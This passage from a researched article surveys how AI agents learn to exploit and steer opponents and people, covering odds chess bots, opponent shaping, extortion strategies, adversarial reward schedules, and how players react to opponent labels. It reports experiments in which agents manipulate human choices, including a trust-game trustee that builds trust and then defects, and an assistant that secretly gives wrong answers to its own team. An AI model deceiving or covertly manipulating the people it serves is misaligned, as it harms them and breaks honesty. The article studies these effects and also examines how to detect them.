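The resulting style looks odd to chess players. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, compares it to playing paper against someone who always plays rock. In one example the program retreats a knight to avoid a trade, although this makes its position objectively worse. A strong engine would probably punish the retreat, but a person who is ahead usually benefits from trades, so avoiding them keeps the game difficult for that person. The program also steers towards unusual pawn structures that its opponents have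 rarely played.

The results against strong players are impressive, although they come mostly from the developers. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports that the knight-odds bot won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) described a contest in which the bot gave up its queen and its opponents gave up only a knight. The first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games would win $300. After the bot scored over 86% in roughly the first 300 games, the organisers gave the humans an extra second per move. Even then, several days passed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize by scoring 20–14.

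A stricter test was held in Jerusalem in November 2025, where players met in person and each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it played without a rook, moving at blitz speed. Every player who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by a conventional engine, and some players lost with an accuracy above 90%.

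If the bots win by exploiting human mistakes, they should do worse when people have more time to avoid those mistakes. The rook-odds bot performed at a rating of 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem, compared with 2909 in blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Human players also get worse at fast chess, and the two groups of opponents were very different, so the 600-point gap is a rough figure. Still, the event's report puts the usual gap between slow and blitz chess at about 500 points and suggests that giving odds widens it.

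The developers wanted these bots to beat people from losing positions, so training rewarded moves that led human-like opponents to make mistakes. The bots exploit habits that are common among chess players, which a player can drop, and don't study the individual they are playing.

People have also found habits to exploit in the bots. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a Lichess blogger describes using a 250-year-old gambit line. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, a developer promised updates that would make openings harder to repeat, so that beating a bot wouldn't become a memory test. The developer also wondered whether the queen-odds bot needed a higher temperature, which would make its moves more random. The bots also tend to allow a draw by repetition when they are far behind. In Jerusalem, weaker players took these draws, while stronger players kept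 trying to win.

Practice also seems to help. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and said that his many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had been useful. A member of Kaufman's forum who had played about 1,400 games and won about 20% of them reported becoming much more alert to stalemate tricks. These are only anecdotes, but they illustrate how a human opponent changes from game to game.

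### Planning for an opponent who learns

*Opponent shaping* means choosing actions for their effect on how an opponent adapts, not only on the current round. The earlier example of the person who folds to 70% of bets can show how this differs from exploitation, if we assume that the person adjusts between sessions. In this version of the example, they call four percentage points more often in the next session for every ten percentage points by which the agent's bluffing rate exceeds 50%.

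An agent that bluffs with every losing hand earns 85 per hand in the first session, but only 75 once the person's calling rate has risen from 30% to 50%. An agent that bluffs with three quarters of its losing hands earns 80 at first and 77.5 after the person adapts, because the calling rate rises only to 40%. Training on first-session earnings alone therefore favours bluffing every time, while training on earnings after the person has adapted favours bluffing less often.

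Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, a method that Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, builds this kind of foresight into training. Let θ₁ stand for the agent's parameters, θ₂ for the opponent's and V₁ for the agent's expected reward. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as though the opponent would stay the same. LOLA adjusts θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

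where Δθ₂ is the change the opponent is about to make to improve its own reward. That change depends partly on what the agent does, so the agent can gain by steering it.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA. It assumes that the agent knows the opponent's learning rule, it relies on calculations that are very noisy in practice, and it looks only one learning step ahead. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not need a formula for how the opponent learns. It treats a series of games as one long game. The opponent updates its policy between games, and training rewards the shaping agent for its total score over the whole series. A sacrifice in the first game can therefore raise the total if it teaches the opponent something that gains the agent more in later games.

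Researchers tested both methods on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a common version of this game, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Agents that learn independently usually end up defecting all the time. Dharna and colleagues recount how LOLA agents surprised their developers by discovering tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and defecting only in response to a defection. M-FOS agents discovered a form of extortion that theorists had described only a decade earlier.

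### How extortion works

William Press and Freeman Dyson described these strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). An extorter doesn't need to learn, or even to remember more than the last round. It cooperates with a probability that depends on what both players just did. For the payoffs above, one such strategy is:

| What happened last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
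|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Press and Dyson proved that probabilities chosen in this way fix a relation between the two players' long-run averages, regardless of how the victim plays:

extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (victim's average − 1)

Each player gets a payoff of 1 when both always defect. The extorter's gain above that level is three times the victim's.

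Suppose the victim always cooperates, and let x be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates too. The extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after a round in which it cooperated and 7/26 after one in which it defected, so in the long run

x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x)

which gives x = 7/11. The victim gets 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the others, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter gets 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the rest, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The extorter's gain over mutual defection is 2.73 and the victim's is 0.91, which is the promised factor of three.

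The victim can't do better than this, because no pair of scores that the game allows and that satisfies the equation gives them more than 1.91. If they always defect, the extorter soon stops cooperating and both players get 1. If they cooperate at random half the time, they average 1.52 and the extorter averages 2.56. A victim who experiments and keeps whatever raises their own score will therefore tend towards full cooperation, which also maximizes the extorter's score.

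An agent that bluffs against someone who folds too often is exploiting a mistake, so it loses its advantage when the human learns. Extortion, in contrast, works because the victim learns to cooperate. Full cooperation is not a mistake if the victim cares only about their own points and the extorter will never change. An agent with a fixed policy can therefore shape how its opponent adapts, provided that the policy rewards the opponent for adapting in ways that benefit the agent.

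Press and Dyson recognised that a victim who understands the situation can instead refuse to cooperate until the extorter offers a fairer deal. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extorter can change its policy, or if the victim cares about something besides their own score.

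### What people do when a program extorts them

Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested extortion on people in *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Participants played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program that followed either an extortionate or a generous strategy. A generous program, unlike an extortionate one, bears the larger part of the loss when the pair falls short of full cooperation.

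The extortionate programs outscored every one of their human opponents, as the theory predicts. But they earned less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. Participants gave up some of their own points to make the extorter lose even more.

This punishment is so effective because, as the equation shows, the extorter loses more points than the victim. In the example above, a victim who switches from full cooperation to cooperating half the time loses 0.39 points a round, while the extorter loses 1.16. An extorter with a higher factor would lose even more for each point its victim gave up. The theory correctly predicted which player would score higher, but it also predicted that the victim would learn to comply, which assumed that people care only about their own score.

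The 2014 experiment doesn't show that people will always resist extortion, because the result may depend on the conditions. *Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Perhaps people need time to discover that cooperating earns them more, and perhaps they see less point in punishing a machine.

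### Shaping between language models

In October 2025, Garcia Segura and colleagues reported that language models can shape one another in repeated games. Both players in every game were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, rather than people. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train them to choose between two actions, such as C for cooperate and D for defect.

One copy, an ordinary learner, saw the rules and the last round, and updated its parameters after each episode of 20 rounds. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a running count of earlier outcomes. It updated its parameters only after five episodes, using the reward from all of them. Its training could therefore favour actions that changed how the ordinary learner played in later episodes. This applies the idea behind M-FOS with a single model, which reads the history as text.

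In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and each got 1 point per round. When a shaper played, it averaged 3.96 points and its opponent 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at the beginning of training, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and finally cooperated less and less. It averaged at least 3.95 against each type of opponent tested, whether the opponent began with a high, medium or low tendency to cooperate. The researchers also gave an ordinary learner a summary of past rounds without the longer training horizon, and found the extra information alone wasn't enough.

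The opponent's score of 0.10 is lower than an extortion victim would accept, since always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1 point a round. The shaper's opponent also did badly in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. It lost almost every round, though choosing heads or tails at random would have guaranteed it an average of zero. These opponents were poor learners as well as victims of shaping, because they had stopped using simple strategies that would have protected them. A person who had lost nearly every round would probably try something else.

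Shaping can also leave the opponent better off. In the stag hunt, two players do best if they both hunt a stag, but each can get a smaller, safer reward by hunting a hare. Pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 points each. When one player was a shaper, both learned to hunt stags and averaged 3.96. The researchers then changed the shaper's reward in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. Its opponent, whose rewards were unchanged, learned to cooperate and averaged 2.86 instead of 1. The effect on the opponent therefore depended heavily on the shaper's reward.

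Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge that they used one small model, simple two-action games and no conversation between the players. The experiment would be hard to repeat with people because each trial contained 500 rounds across its parallel games, and training lasted 200 to 300 epochs. A developer who wanted to shape people this way would therefore first need a model of how they learn.

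## Steering choices with a learned model of the player

An agent can't train against people as fast as it can against copies of itself, because people play slowly and expect payment. Developers can instead fit a neural network to records of human choices and train the agent against that network, as the Leela volunteers did for chess. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) ran the founding experiment on steering people with this method, reported in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained programs to push people's choices towards a target, then tested the programs on more than 600 participants from the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

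### Practising on a stand-in for people

For each task, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a *learner model* to the choices of people who played without any attempt to steer them, then froze the model. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network, which they call the adversary, to steer the frozen model. They tested the adversary on new people only after this training.

The learner model is a recurrent neural network, which means that it keeps a short list of numbers, its internal state, and updates the list after every trial. It takes in the player's last action, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. Fitting the model means minimising

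L(θ) = −Σ log π(a_t)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, a_t is the action a person took on trial t, and π(a_t) is the probability the model gave to that action. The sum runs over every trial of every person. A choice to which the model gave 80% adds 0.22 to the total, and a choice to which it gave 10% adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Each network uses the same parameters for every player, and its internal state tracks the current player's history. Dezfouli and colleagues modeled people with networks of 3 to 10 units, depending on the task. They kept the networks small partly to avoid poor predictions in situations that the data didn't cover.

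The adversary decides what happens next to the player, such as whether pressing a button earns a reward. The adversary's own reward, added up over the whole session, depends on whether the player does what the researchers want, so it influences the player as a means to that reward, as the researchers intended.

When a real person plays, the learner model stops making choices. It receives the person's actions, updates its internal state and passes that state to the adversary. This arrangement is a *closed loop*, because the person's actions affect what the adversary does next. An *open-loop* adversary also trains on the learner model, but it never receives the person's actions or the model's internal state, so its plan doesn't depend on who is playing. Both types of adversary are frozen agents.

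| Task | What the adversary decides | Loop | People used to fit the model | New people tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | Which buttons would pay on each trial | Closed | 484 | 157 |
| Go/no-go | When the rare shape appears | Open | 770 | 139 |
| Trust game | How much money to pay back | Closed | 232 | 209 and 155, for two adversaries |

### Hiding rewards behind a button

In the two-button task, participants made 100 choices between a square on the left and a square on the right. A smiley face meant the choice had earned one cent, and a sad face meant it had earned nothing. The adversary's goal was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

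The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each button, so it couldn't take the easy approach of rewarding only the target. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the task and this rule in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, and calculated that there are about 6 × 10^46 ways to place the rewards.

The rule leaves a loophole because a reward counts towards a button's 25 even if the person never sees it. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each button will give a reward on that trial, and the person then sees the result only for the button they press. The adversary can therefore assign the other button's rewards to trials when the person is very likely to press the target.

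As a simplified example, suppose someone presses the target 95% of the time during 50 of the trials and 50% of the time during the other 50. The adversary puts all 25 rewards for each button into the trials where the person favours the target. On average, the person presses the target 72.5 times and collects 23.75 rewards from it, and presses the other button 27.5 times and collects 1.25. The target therefore seems to give a reward 33% of the time and the other button less than 5%, so it is sensible for the person to prefer the target, given what they have seen.

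The 157 people who played against the trained adversary chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with a baseline of 50%. The baseline is an assumption about what equal rewards would produce, because Dezfouli and colleagues didn't also test a new group with randomly placed rewards.

To find out how the adversary worked, the researchers let it play the learner model and looked at individual sessions. In one session, the adversary started by rewarding the target button several times in a row. Once the model had settled on that button, the adversary used up the other button's rewards on trials when the model wasn't choosing it, so the model never saw them. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later without weakening the model's preference much. When the model switched to the other button, the adversary briefly increased the rewards for the target until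 the model came back.

Another simulated player tended to switch back to the target button after an unrewarded press of the other one. The adversary placed a reward on the other button for that next trial, when the player was likely to choose the target. These examples come from sample simulations, so they don't establish which tactic worked on any particular person.

### Making mistakes more likely

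The go/no-go task measures how well people can hold back a habitual response. Participants saw 350 shapes one after another and had to press the space bar for the common shape, which made up 90% of trials, and do nothing for the rare one. The adversary controlled when the rare shapes appeared, but not how many there were. It earned reward when participants pressed for the rare shape or failed to press for the common one.

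People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's ordering, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes appeared at random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, probably because people in the training data were more likely to press wrongly at that stage. It couldn't save them all for the end, since people would then only need to stay alert briefly.

Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, though Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the task gives the adversary little room to influence errors. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because the analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors. The researchers collected the random-order data first, to train the learner model, so a change in who was working on the platform could account for part of the gap. Still, the adversary was open-loop, so if the effect is real, a schedule that suits the average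 player can steer people without any information about the individual.

### When the adversary is an opponent

In both of these tasks, the adversary controls the environment by deciding which choices are rewarded or what appears on the screen, as a slot machine operator or game level designer might. A Go or poker agent can reward or frustrate its opponent only through its own moves, and those moves can lose it points.

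The trust game comes closer to this because the adversary is one of the two players. In each of ten rounds, a human investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to the adversary, which plays the trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee then returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary, called MAX, to earn as much as possible. Its reward in each round was three times the investment minus the repayment. If the game had only one round, MAX would keep everything, but with more rounds to come, a repayment also affects what the investor sends next. In the training data, where the trustee had repaid at random, people generally invested more after receiving a larger share.

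Suppose there are two rounds, and the investor sends 10 units in the first, so the trustee receives 30. If the trustee keeps all 30 and the investor responds by sending only 4 in the second round, the trustee gets another 12, for a total of 42. If the trustee instead repays 75%, it keeps 7.5 from the first round. If this persuades the investor to send 16 in the second, the trustee receives 48, keeps it all and finishes with 55.5. The investor ends up with 36.5 units, less than the 40 they would have had by never investing.

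MAX learned a longer version of this strategy. It made large repayments in the early rounds, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at the start, it repaid up to 75% to encourage them. This is opponent shaping, as in LOLA and M-FOS, but with people as the opponents.

With 209 people as investors, MAX earned significantly more than the random trustee had. The random trustee was fairly easy to beat, since picking at random among the five repayments gives back half of the money on average. A trustee that always returned 25% might also have earned more than the random one. Testing one would have shown how much of MAX's gain came from the timing of its repayments and how much came from simply returning less.

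The second adversary, FAIR, used the same method with a different reward. It received nothing until the last round, and then a penalty equal to the gap between the two players' total earnings. If the investor sends x and gets back r, the investor has 20 − x + r and the trustee has 3x − r. These are equal when

r = 2x − 10

If the investor sends 10, the trustee therefore equalizes the payoffs by repaying 10 out of 30, which leaves each player with 20. If the investor sends 20, the trustee equalizes them by repaying 30 out of 60, which leaves each with 30. If the investor sends less than 5, no repayment can equalize them, because the investor has more even if the trustee keeps everything.

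If earnings were equalised in each round separately, each player would finish the round with 10 units plus the amount invested. A cautious investor who sent 6 units would end up with 16, less than by sending nothing. FAIR avoided this by repaying generously in the early rounds to build trust, and only later matching its repayments to the investments. The earnings gap was significantly smaller for the 155 people who played with FAIR than for those who faced MAX or the random trustee.

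### From the model to real people

An adversary trained only on a model of the player may have learned to steer the model and not the person. In the two-button task, the adversary got the model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for people. Measured from 50%, its effect on people was therefore about three quarters of its effect on the model.

The adversary's score may have dropped partly because the model was trained on one group of people and the adversary played another. The model learned from the choices of 484 people in Dan and Loewenstein's project, while Dezfouli and colleagues recruited the 157 opponents themselves. To test the method without this difference, they also trained a learner model on 1,000 simulated players that used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. The adversary scored 73.8% against that model and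 73.4% against the Q-learners themselves, so its score barely fell when the players were simple and came from a single source.

Steering works much less well when it is based on the wrong model of the player. When the researchers tested the adversary trained for people against a model of Q-learners, it reached only 55.2%. The adversary trained for Q-learners reached 58.1% against the model of people. Dan and Loewenstein had found the same in simulations with schedules fixed in advance. A schedule designed for a Q-learner produced 64% when a Q-learner made the choices, while one designed for a different model of choice produced 53%. A simple schedule that they designed by intuition produced 55%.

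The adversary also tends to push the learner model into sequences that ordinary players never encountered. The model's predictions may be poor there, and the adversary can learn a trick that works only because of the model's errors, so it is very important to test the adversary on new people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest collecting new data from people who face the adversary, refitting the model and repeating the cycle. They conjecture that this would often converge, but they didn't try it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Influenced Games* (2024) describes a program that adjusts a game's rewards to steer its players. It reports tests against a panel of other machine-learning models, so how well the program would steer people is unknown.

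### Can a simple rule do as well?

No other team appears to have repeated the 2020 experiments directly. The closest to an independent test is the competition for which Dan and Loewenstein devised the two-button task. Researchers submitted schedules or algorithms for placing the rewards, and the organisers tested them on more than 3,000 people, each of whom faced one entry.

In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem describe an entry they wrote by hand. They guessed that people like regularity and will stick with an option that offers it. Their program rewarded every second press of the target button, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that the player kept discovering a new pattern. Pressing the other button interrupted the pattern. The program placed the other button's rewards on trials where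 the target would also be rewarded, or left them until the end.

The 262 people who faced the two versions of this program chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as the learned adversary's 70%. The two programs were tested by different teams on different people, so the comparison is indirect, but the similar result makes the earlier one more credible. The neural network also looks less important, because someone with a good idea about psychology could steer people just as far in this task without a learner model. However, the learned method also worked in two other tasks, and the researchers didn't have to think of the tactics themselves.

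The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), instead conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that quantitative models shaped choices more successfully than qualitative principles. According to Technion UK (2025), the best schedule came from a psychological model called CATIE, not a neural network. Yet the program that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues built on a qualitative principle beat every other entry.

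The likely explanation is that the competition had two tracks. In one, entrants fixed the whole schedule in advance, and the organisers' conclusion seems to concern that track. In the other, programs could respond to each of the player's choices. One version of the pattern-based program beat the leading fixed schedule by an estimated 3 to 8 percentage points. Reacting to the player seems to help, and may have mattered more here than whether the program was based on a model or a hunch.

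Being steered slightly reduced the players' winnings. Those who faced the pattern-based program won about 25 rewards on average, which is what random pressing would earn. Within that group, people who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest, a difference worth about three cents.

The low stakes in these experiments limit how well their results apply to more serious games. Participants in the 2020 study received 40 cents, plus one cent for each smiley face or unit of money. Someone who invested nothing in the trust game would have earned $2 from its ten rounds. People might explore more, or become suspicious sooner, if a wrong choice cost them more money. They might also work out the adversary's strategy in a longer session. MAX's strategy especially depends on having a new investor each time, because anyone who has played against it once knows how the game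 ends.

### Learning from recordings of people

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did without a separate learner model and instead trained agents directly on recordings of people playing together. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The agent arranged the situation so that the person's likely response would raise the agent's reward. The person was the agent's partner and so had no reason to resist, but the same method works between opponents.

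*Offline* reinforcement learning means that the agent can't try anything out during training. It has only the recordings, from which it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, a′ is the agent's next action there, and γ is the discount factor.

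This formula allows the agent to combine events from different games. In one recording, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, picks it up and delivers the soup. The delivery gives a high value to situations where a plate is near the partner. The formula then passes some of that value back to the act of putting a plate there, even though nobody in the recordings did so to influence a partner. Hong and colleagues' method also lowers its estimates for actions that rarely occur in the data, which makes the agent less likely to rely on estimates based on too little data.

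The recordings came from ordinary play and from a few games in which one person had a small extra incentive to move ingredients to the counters. Hong and colleagues then gave the agent new goals that its human partners didn't know about. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes.

In the delivery task, the agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and then fetch ingredients. In an example from the paper, the human drops an onion and takes the plate. Hong and colleagues checked that this manoeuvre didn't appear in the recordings. *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, an article from Science News Explores, reports that teams with this agent averaged 220 points in the delivery task, about 50% more than with the next best training method, and 165 in the tomato task, about double what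 other teams scored.

A second experiment tried to influence the partner's strategy over a longer period. The agent also estimated from recent moves what its partner was trying to do. Tomato soups again earned double. The agent learned to block its partner when they headed for the onions and to return to its own work once they turned to the tomatoes. The recordings for this experiment were more helpful than the earlier ones because one player in each pair knew about the bonus and had a reason to influence the other.

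A team might score higher because the agent influenced the human or because the agent is better at cooking. To test this, Hong and colleagues paired the agents with a scripted partner that always went for the onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents did about equally well. The new agent did better only with partners who could respond to it, which is good evidence that its advantage came from influencing them.

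They also cite the rise in reward between the first and last 100 steps of each game, but this is weaker evidence. The pots are empty at the start and the first soup takes time to cook, so some increase would happen with any competent partner. Only ten people took part, and all ten played in both experiments, so they had plenty of time to get used to the game.

An agent can influence its partner by adding an option, such as putting a plate within reach, or by removing one, such as standing in front of the onions. Micah Carroll, the lead researcher on the changing-preferences paper discussed earlier, told Science News Explores that people don't yet have good ways to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept. Someone might let an AI argue for a strategy but not want it to force one on them.

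### Turning a team against itself

The same techniques can harm the people an agent is supposed to help. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played a trivia game with an AI assistant. After each question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The assistant behaved normally for ten rounds. For the remaining 15, without the students' knowledge, it used a model of how their trust changes to choose when to give wrong answers.

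The researchers compared two such models. One came from psychological theory and assumed that trust depends on a count of past successes and failures. The other was a neural network fitted to data from teams. Scores fell under attacks using either model, but only the neural network's attack lowered them significantly from the opening rounds, and it lowered them significantly more than the theory-based attack. As in the two-button task, a better model of people made steering more effective.

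Each team's opening rounds served as its baseline, so tiredness could explain some of the fall, but it less easily explains the difference between the two attacks. The students learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had lost them points. The attack also relied on everyone learning the right answer after each round. Musaffar and colleagues expect it to be largely ineffective in real settings, where feedback is often slow or ambiguous.

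An opponent in a competitive game starts with less trust to abuse than an assistant does. But MAX had much the same problem in the trust game as this assistant. Both had to behave well enough, for long enough, that people would still respond to them after they stopped behaving well.

### Could anyone detect the steering?

A player in the two-button task sees only a series of smiley and sad faces and cannot know where the other rewards were. Someone with records of many players might be better able to detect an adversary. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting a recurrent network with only four hidden units to each person's choices and looking for signs of an adversary in how the network behaves.

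George and colleagues tested where a player's preference would settle if the same event kept happening, such as pressing one button repeatedly without a reward. In the fitted network, the preference moves a little after each press until it settles at a value called a fixed point. They report that this value was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards. If these are log odds, as the paper's units suggest, the probability of choosing one of the options rises from 44% to 75%. The adversary would thus have changed how people respond to failure, as well as how often they choose the target.

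George and colleagues also report a similar reversal for the go/no-go task, and a correlation of −0.60 between a person's baseline fixed point and how far the adversary could steer them. About 36% of people resisted the adversary, and they tended to have almost no preference at baseline. The researchers suggest that a company or regulator could calculate each user's fixed point and flag any that drifted outside the normal range.

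The website of the machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper but does not indicate whether it belongs to the main programme or a workshop. The abstract reports no new participants, and the paper's two tasks match those of Dezfouli and colleagues, who made their data public, so this is probably a new analysis of the old experiments. If so, testing the claim that susceptibility is predictable before any steering begins would require a new experiment, because the people in the 2020 study faced the adversary from their first choice, leaving no earlier period in which to measure their baseline.

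A flag would also show only that a person's choices had become unusual. People might learn the same persistence after failure from a harmless game that rewards them rarely but reliably. The competition's public data are a good way to check this, because they cover thousands of people under many known schedules, some of which hardly steered anyone. If the fixed point moved just as far under those weak schedules, it would be a poor way to detect steering.

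Detecting steering by an opponent is even harder. The proposed test examines reward schedules and the timing of stimuli, and in the two tasks it is based on, an adversary controls the environment. In the trust game, MAX steered people through repayments that any human trustee could have made.

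## What players are told about their opponent

The money MAX paid back changed how much people invested. The organiser of a game can also change how people play by describing their opponent differently, even if the agent's moves stay the same. Someone who reads "you are playing an AI" may bid less or stop being generous before the AI has done anything.

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, give these two kinds of change separate names. An *opponent effect* is a change in a player's behaviour caused by how the opponent actually plays. An *information effect* is a change caused by what the player hears or reads about the opponent. Write Y(d, k) for the average outcome when people read description d and face opponent k. Then

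opponent effect = Y(d, agent) − Y(d, human)

information effect = Y(d, k) − Y(d′, k)

The opponent effect is found by comparing two opponents under the same description, and the information effect by comparing two descriptions of the same opponent. The opponent effect is influence in the sense used so far because it depends on the agent's policy. The information effect depends on whoever writes the description and can occur without a change in policy.

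An experiment that varies only what players are told about their opponent can't measure the effect of how the opponent plays, or vice versa. The most natural experiment varies both at once, which mixes the two effects. Suppose researchers truthfully tell half of their participants that they face a human and the other half that they face an AI trained to play optimally. Ferraz and Houf's estimates from their auction imply a typical price of 62.9 points for the first group and 38.1 for the second. Of that 24.8-point gap, 9.3 points come from how the AI plays and 15.5 from the descriptions. To separate the two effects, researchers need people who face the same opponent after reading different descriptions, and people who face different opponents after reading the same description.

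### An auction that is hard to leave

Ferraz and Houf recruited 1,395 people in the UK through the online platform Prolific in February and March 2026. They formed 362 pairs of two people and 671 pairs of a person and an AI agent. Each pair played 30 rounds of an auction for a prize of 100 points. Both players pay their final bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. A click raises a player's bid to 5 points above the current highest bid, and players can click even when they are ahead. Only the player who is behind can concede, and the round ends when that player concedes or does nothing for ten seconds.

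These rules create a trap. Suppose one player has bid 95 and the other 100. If the player at 95 concedes, she loses 95 points. If she raises to 105 and wins, she pays 105 for a prize of 100 and loses only 5. Even if she plans to give up after this raise, it is worth making if the chance that her opponent concedes is above 10%. The opponent then faces the same choice, between losing 100 by conceding and losing 10 by winning at 110. Each raise can make sense at the time, but it increases the players' combined loss.

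About one pair in seven had an average closing price above the value of the prize, and 3.8% averaged at least twice its value. The typical pair was more careful, with an average price of 50. Five points were worth one penny, so the stakes were small. A player who finished with a negative total received no bonus, so someone already far below zero had little reason to stop.

Before playing, each participant read one of nine descriptions of their opponent. Some named the type of opponent, such as "a human" or "an AI trained to play optimally". Others gave two types as equally likely, and one was just "an opponent". Every description was true, so some combinations of description and opponent never occurred. For example, nobody who read "a human" faced a machine. But each type of opponent appeared under several descriptions, which is enough to estimate the effects of both the description and the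 opponent if those effects add together.

### How the two agents learned to bid

In the first 206 pairs, both players were people who knew they were playing a human. Their roughly 104,000 decisions became the training data for both agents. Each agent is a neural network that takes in the bids, who is ahead, recent activity and the round number. One output determines whether the agent keeps bidding or concedes, and another sets how long it waits, so that it doesn't bid faster than a person would.

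The first agent, AI-Imitate, is a learner model that plays the game itself. It learned from recordings of people playing to predict what they usually did in each situation, and it did the same. The second, AI-Optimal, learned from the same recordings but gave more weight to decisions that led to better results than players usually got from similar positions. For example, if people who conceded early at a certain point tended to finish better off than those who fought on, AI-Optimal would copy the early concessions more strongly. A penalty for departing too far from AI-Imitate kept AI-Optimal's play plausible.

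"Optimal" therefore describes the goal of the training. Ferraz and Houf don't claim that the agent found the best strategy or an equilibrium, and it often lost. Neither agent was updated during play. Over 30 rounds against people, AI-Optimal averaged 171 points and AI-Imitate averaged −12, but a few very good sessions raised AI-Optimal's average. The median session ended at −85 for AI-Optimal and −102 for AI-Imitate.

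### What raised and lowered the price

Ferraz and Houf estimated the price in a typical pair with a model whose baseline is people who faced a human and whose description mentioned only "an opponent". The median price in that group was 56.2 points. The model adds one number for each type of opponent the description named as possible, and another for the opponent the person actually faced. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real effect.

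| Change from "an opponent" and a human opponent | Effect on median price | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Description names a human | +6.7 | 0.021 |
| Description names an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | 0.013 |
| Description names "an AI" | −3.2 | 0.28 |
| Description names an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | 0.93 |
| Actual opponent is AI-Imitate | −9.3 | 0.016 |
| Actual opponent is AI-Optimal | −9.3 | 0.004 |

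Expecting a human opponent and expecting an optimising machine moved prices in opposite directions. Telling players only that they faced "an AI" had no detectable effect, though the estimate of −3.2 is compatible with a modest one. The kind of AI people imagine seems to matter more than whether they imagine an AI at all.

Facing either agent also lowered prices by about 9.3 points. In the first round, though, pairs with an agent reached a median price of about 75, compared with 47 for two people. By the third or fourth round, their prices had fallen below those of the human pairs.

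Despite the lower prices, both players finished with a positive total in only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. If a round ends with bids of 50 and 45, the winner gains 50 and the loser loses 45, so the pair makes 5 points together. For both to finish ahead, they need to share the wins and keep the bids low, and some human pairs managed this by taking turns. The agents had few examples of this to learn from, because only 28 of the 206 pairs in their training data finished with both players ahead. A differently trained agent might well do better. Describing the opponent as an optimising AI also reduced the chance that both players finished ahead, by an estimated 4.6 percentage points.

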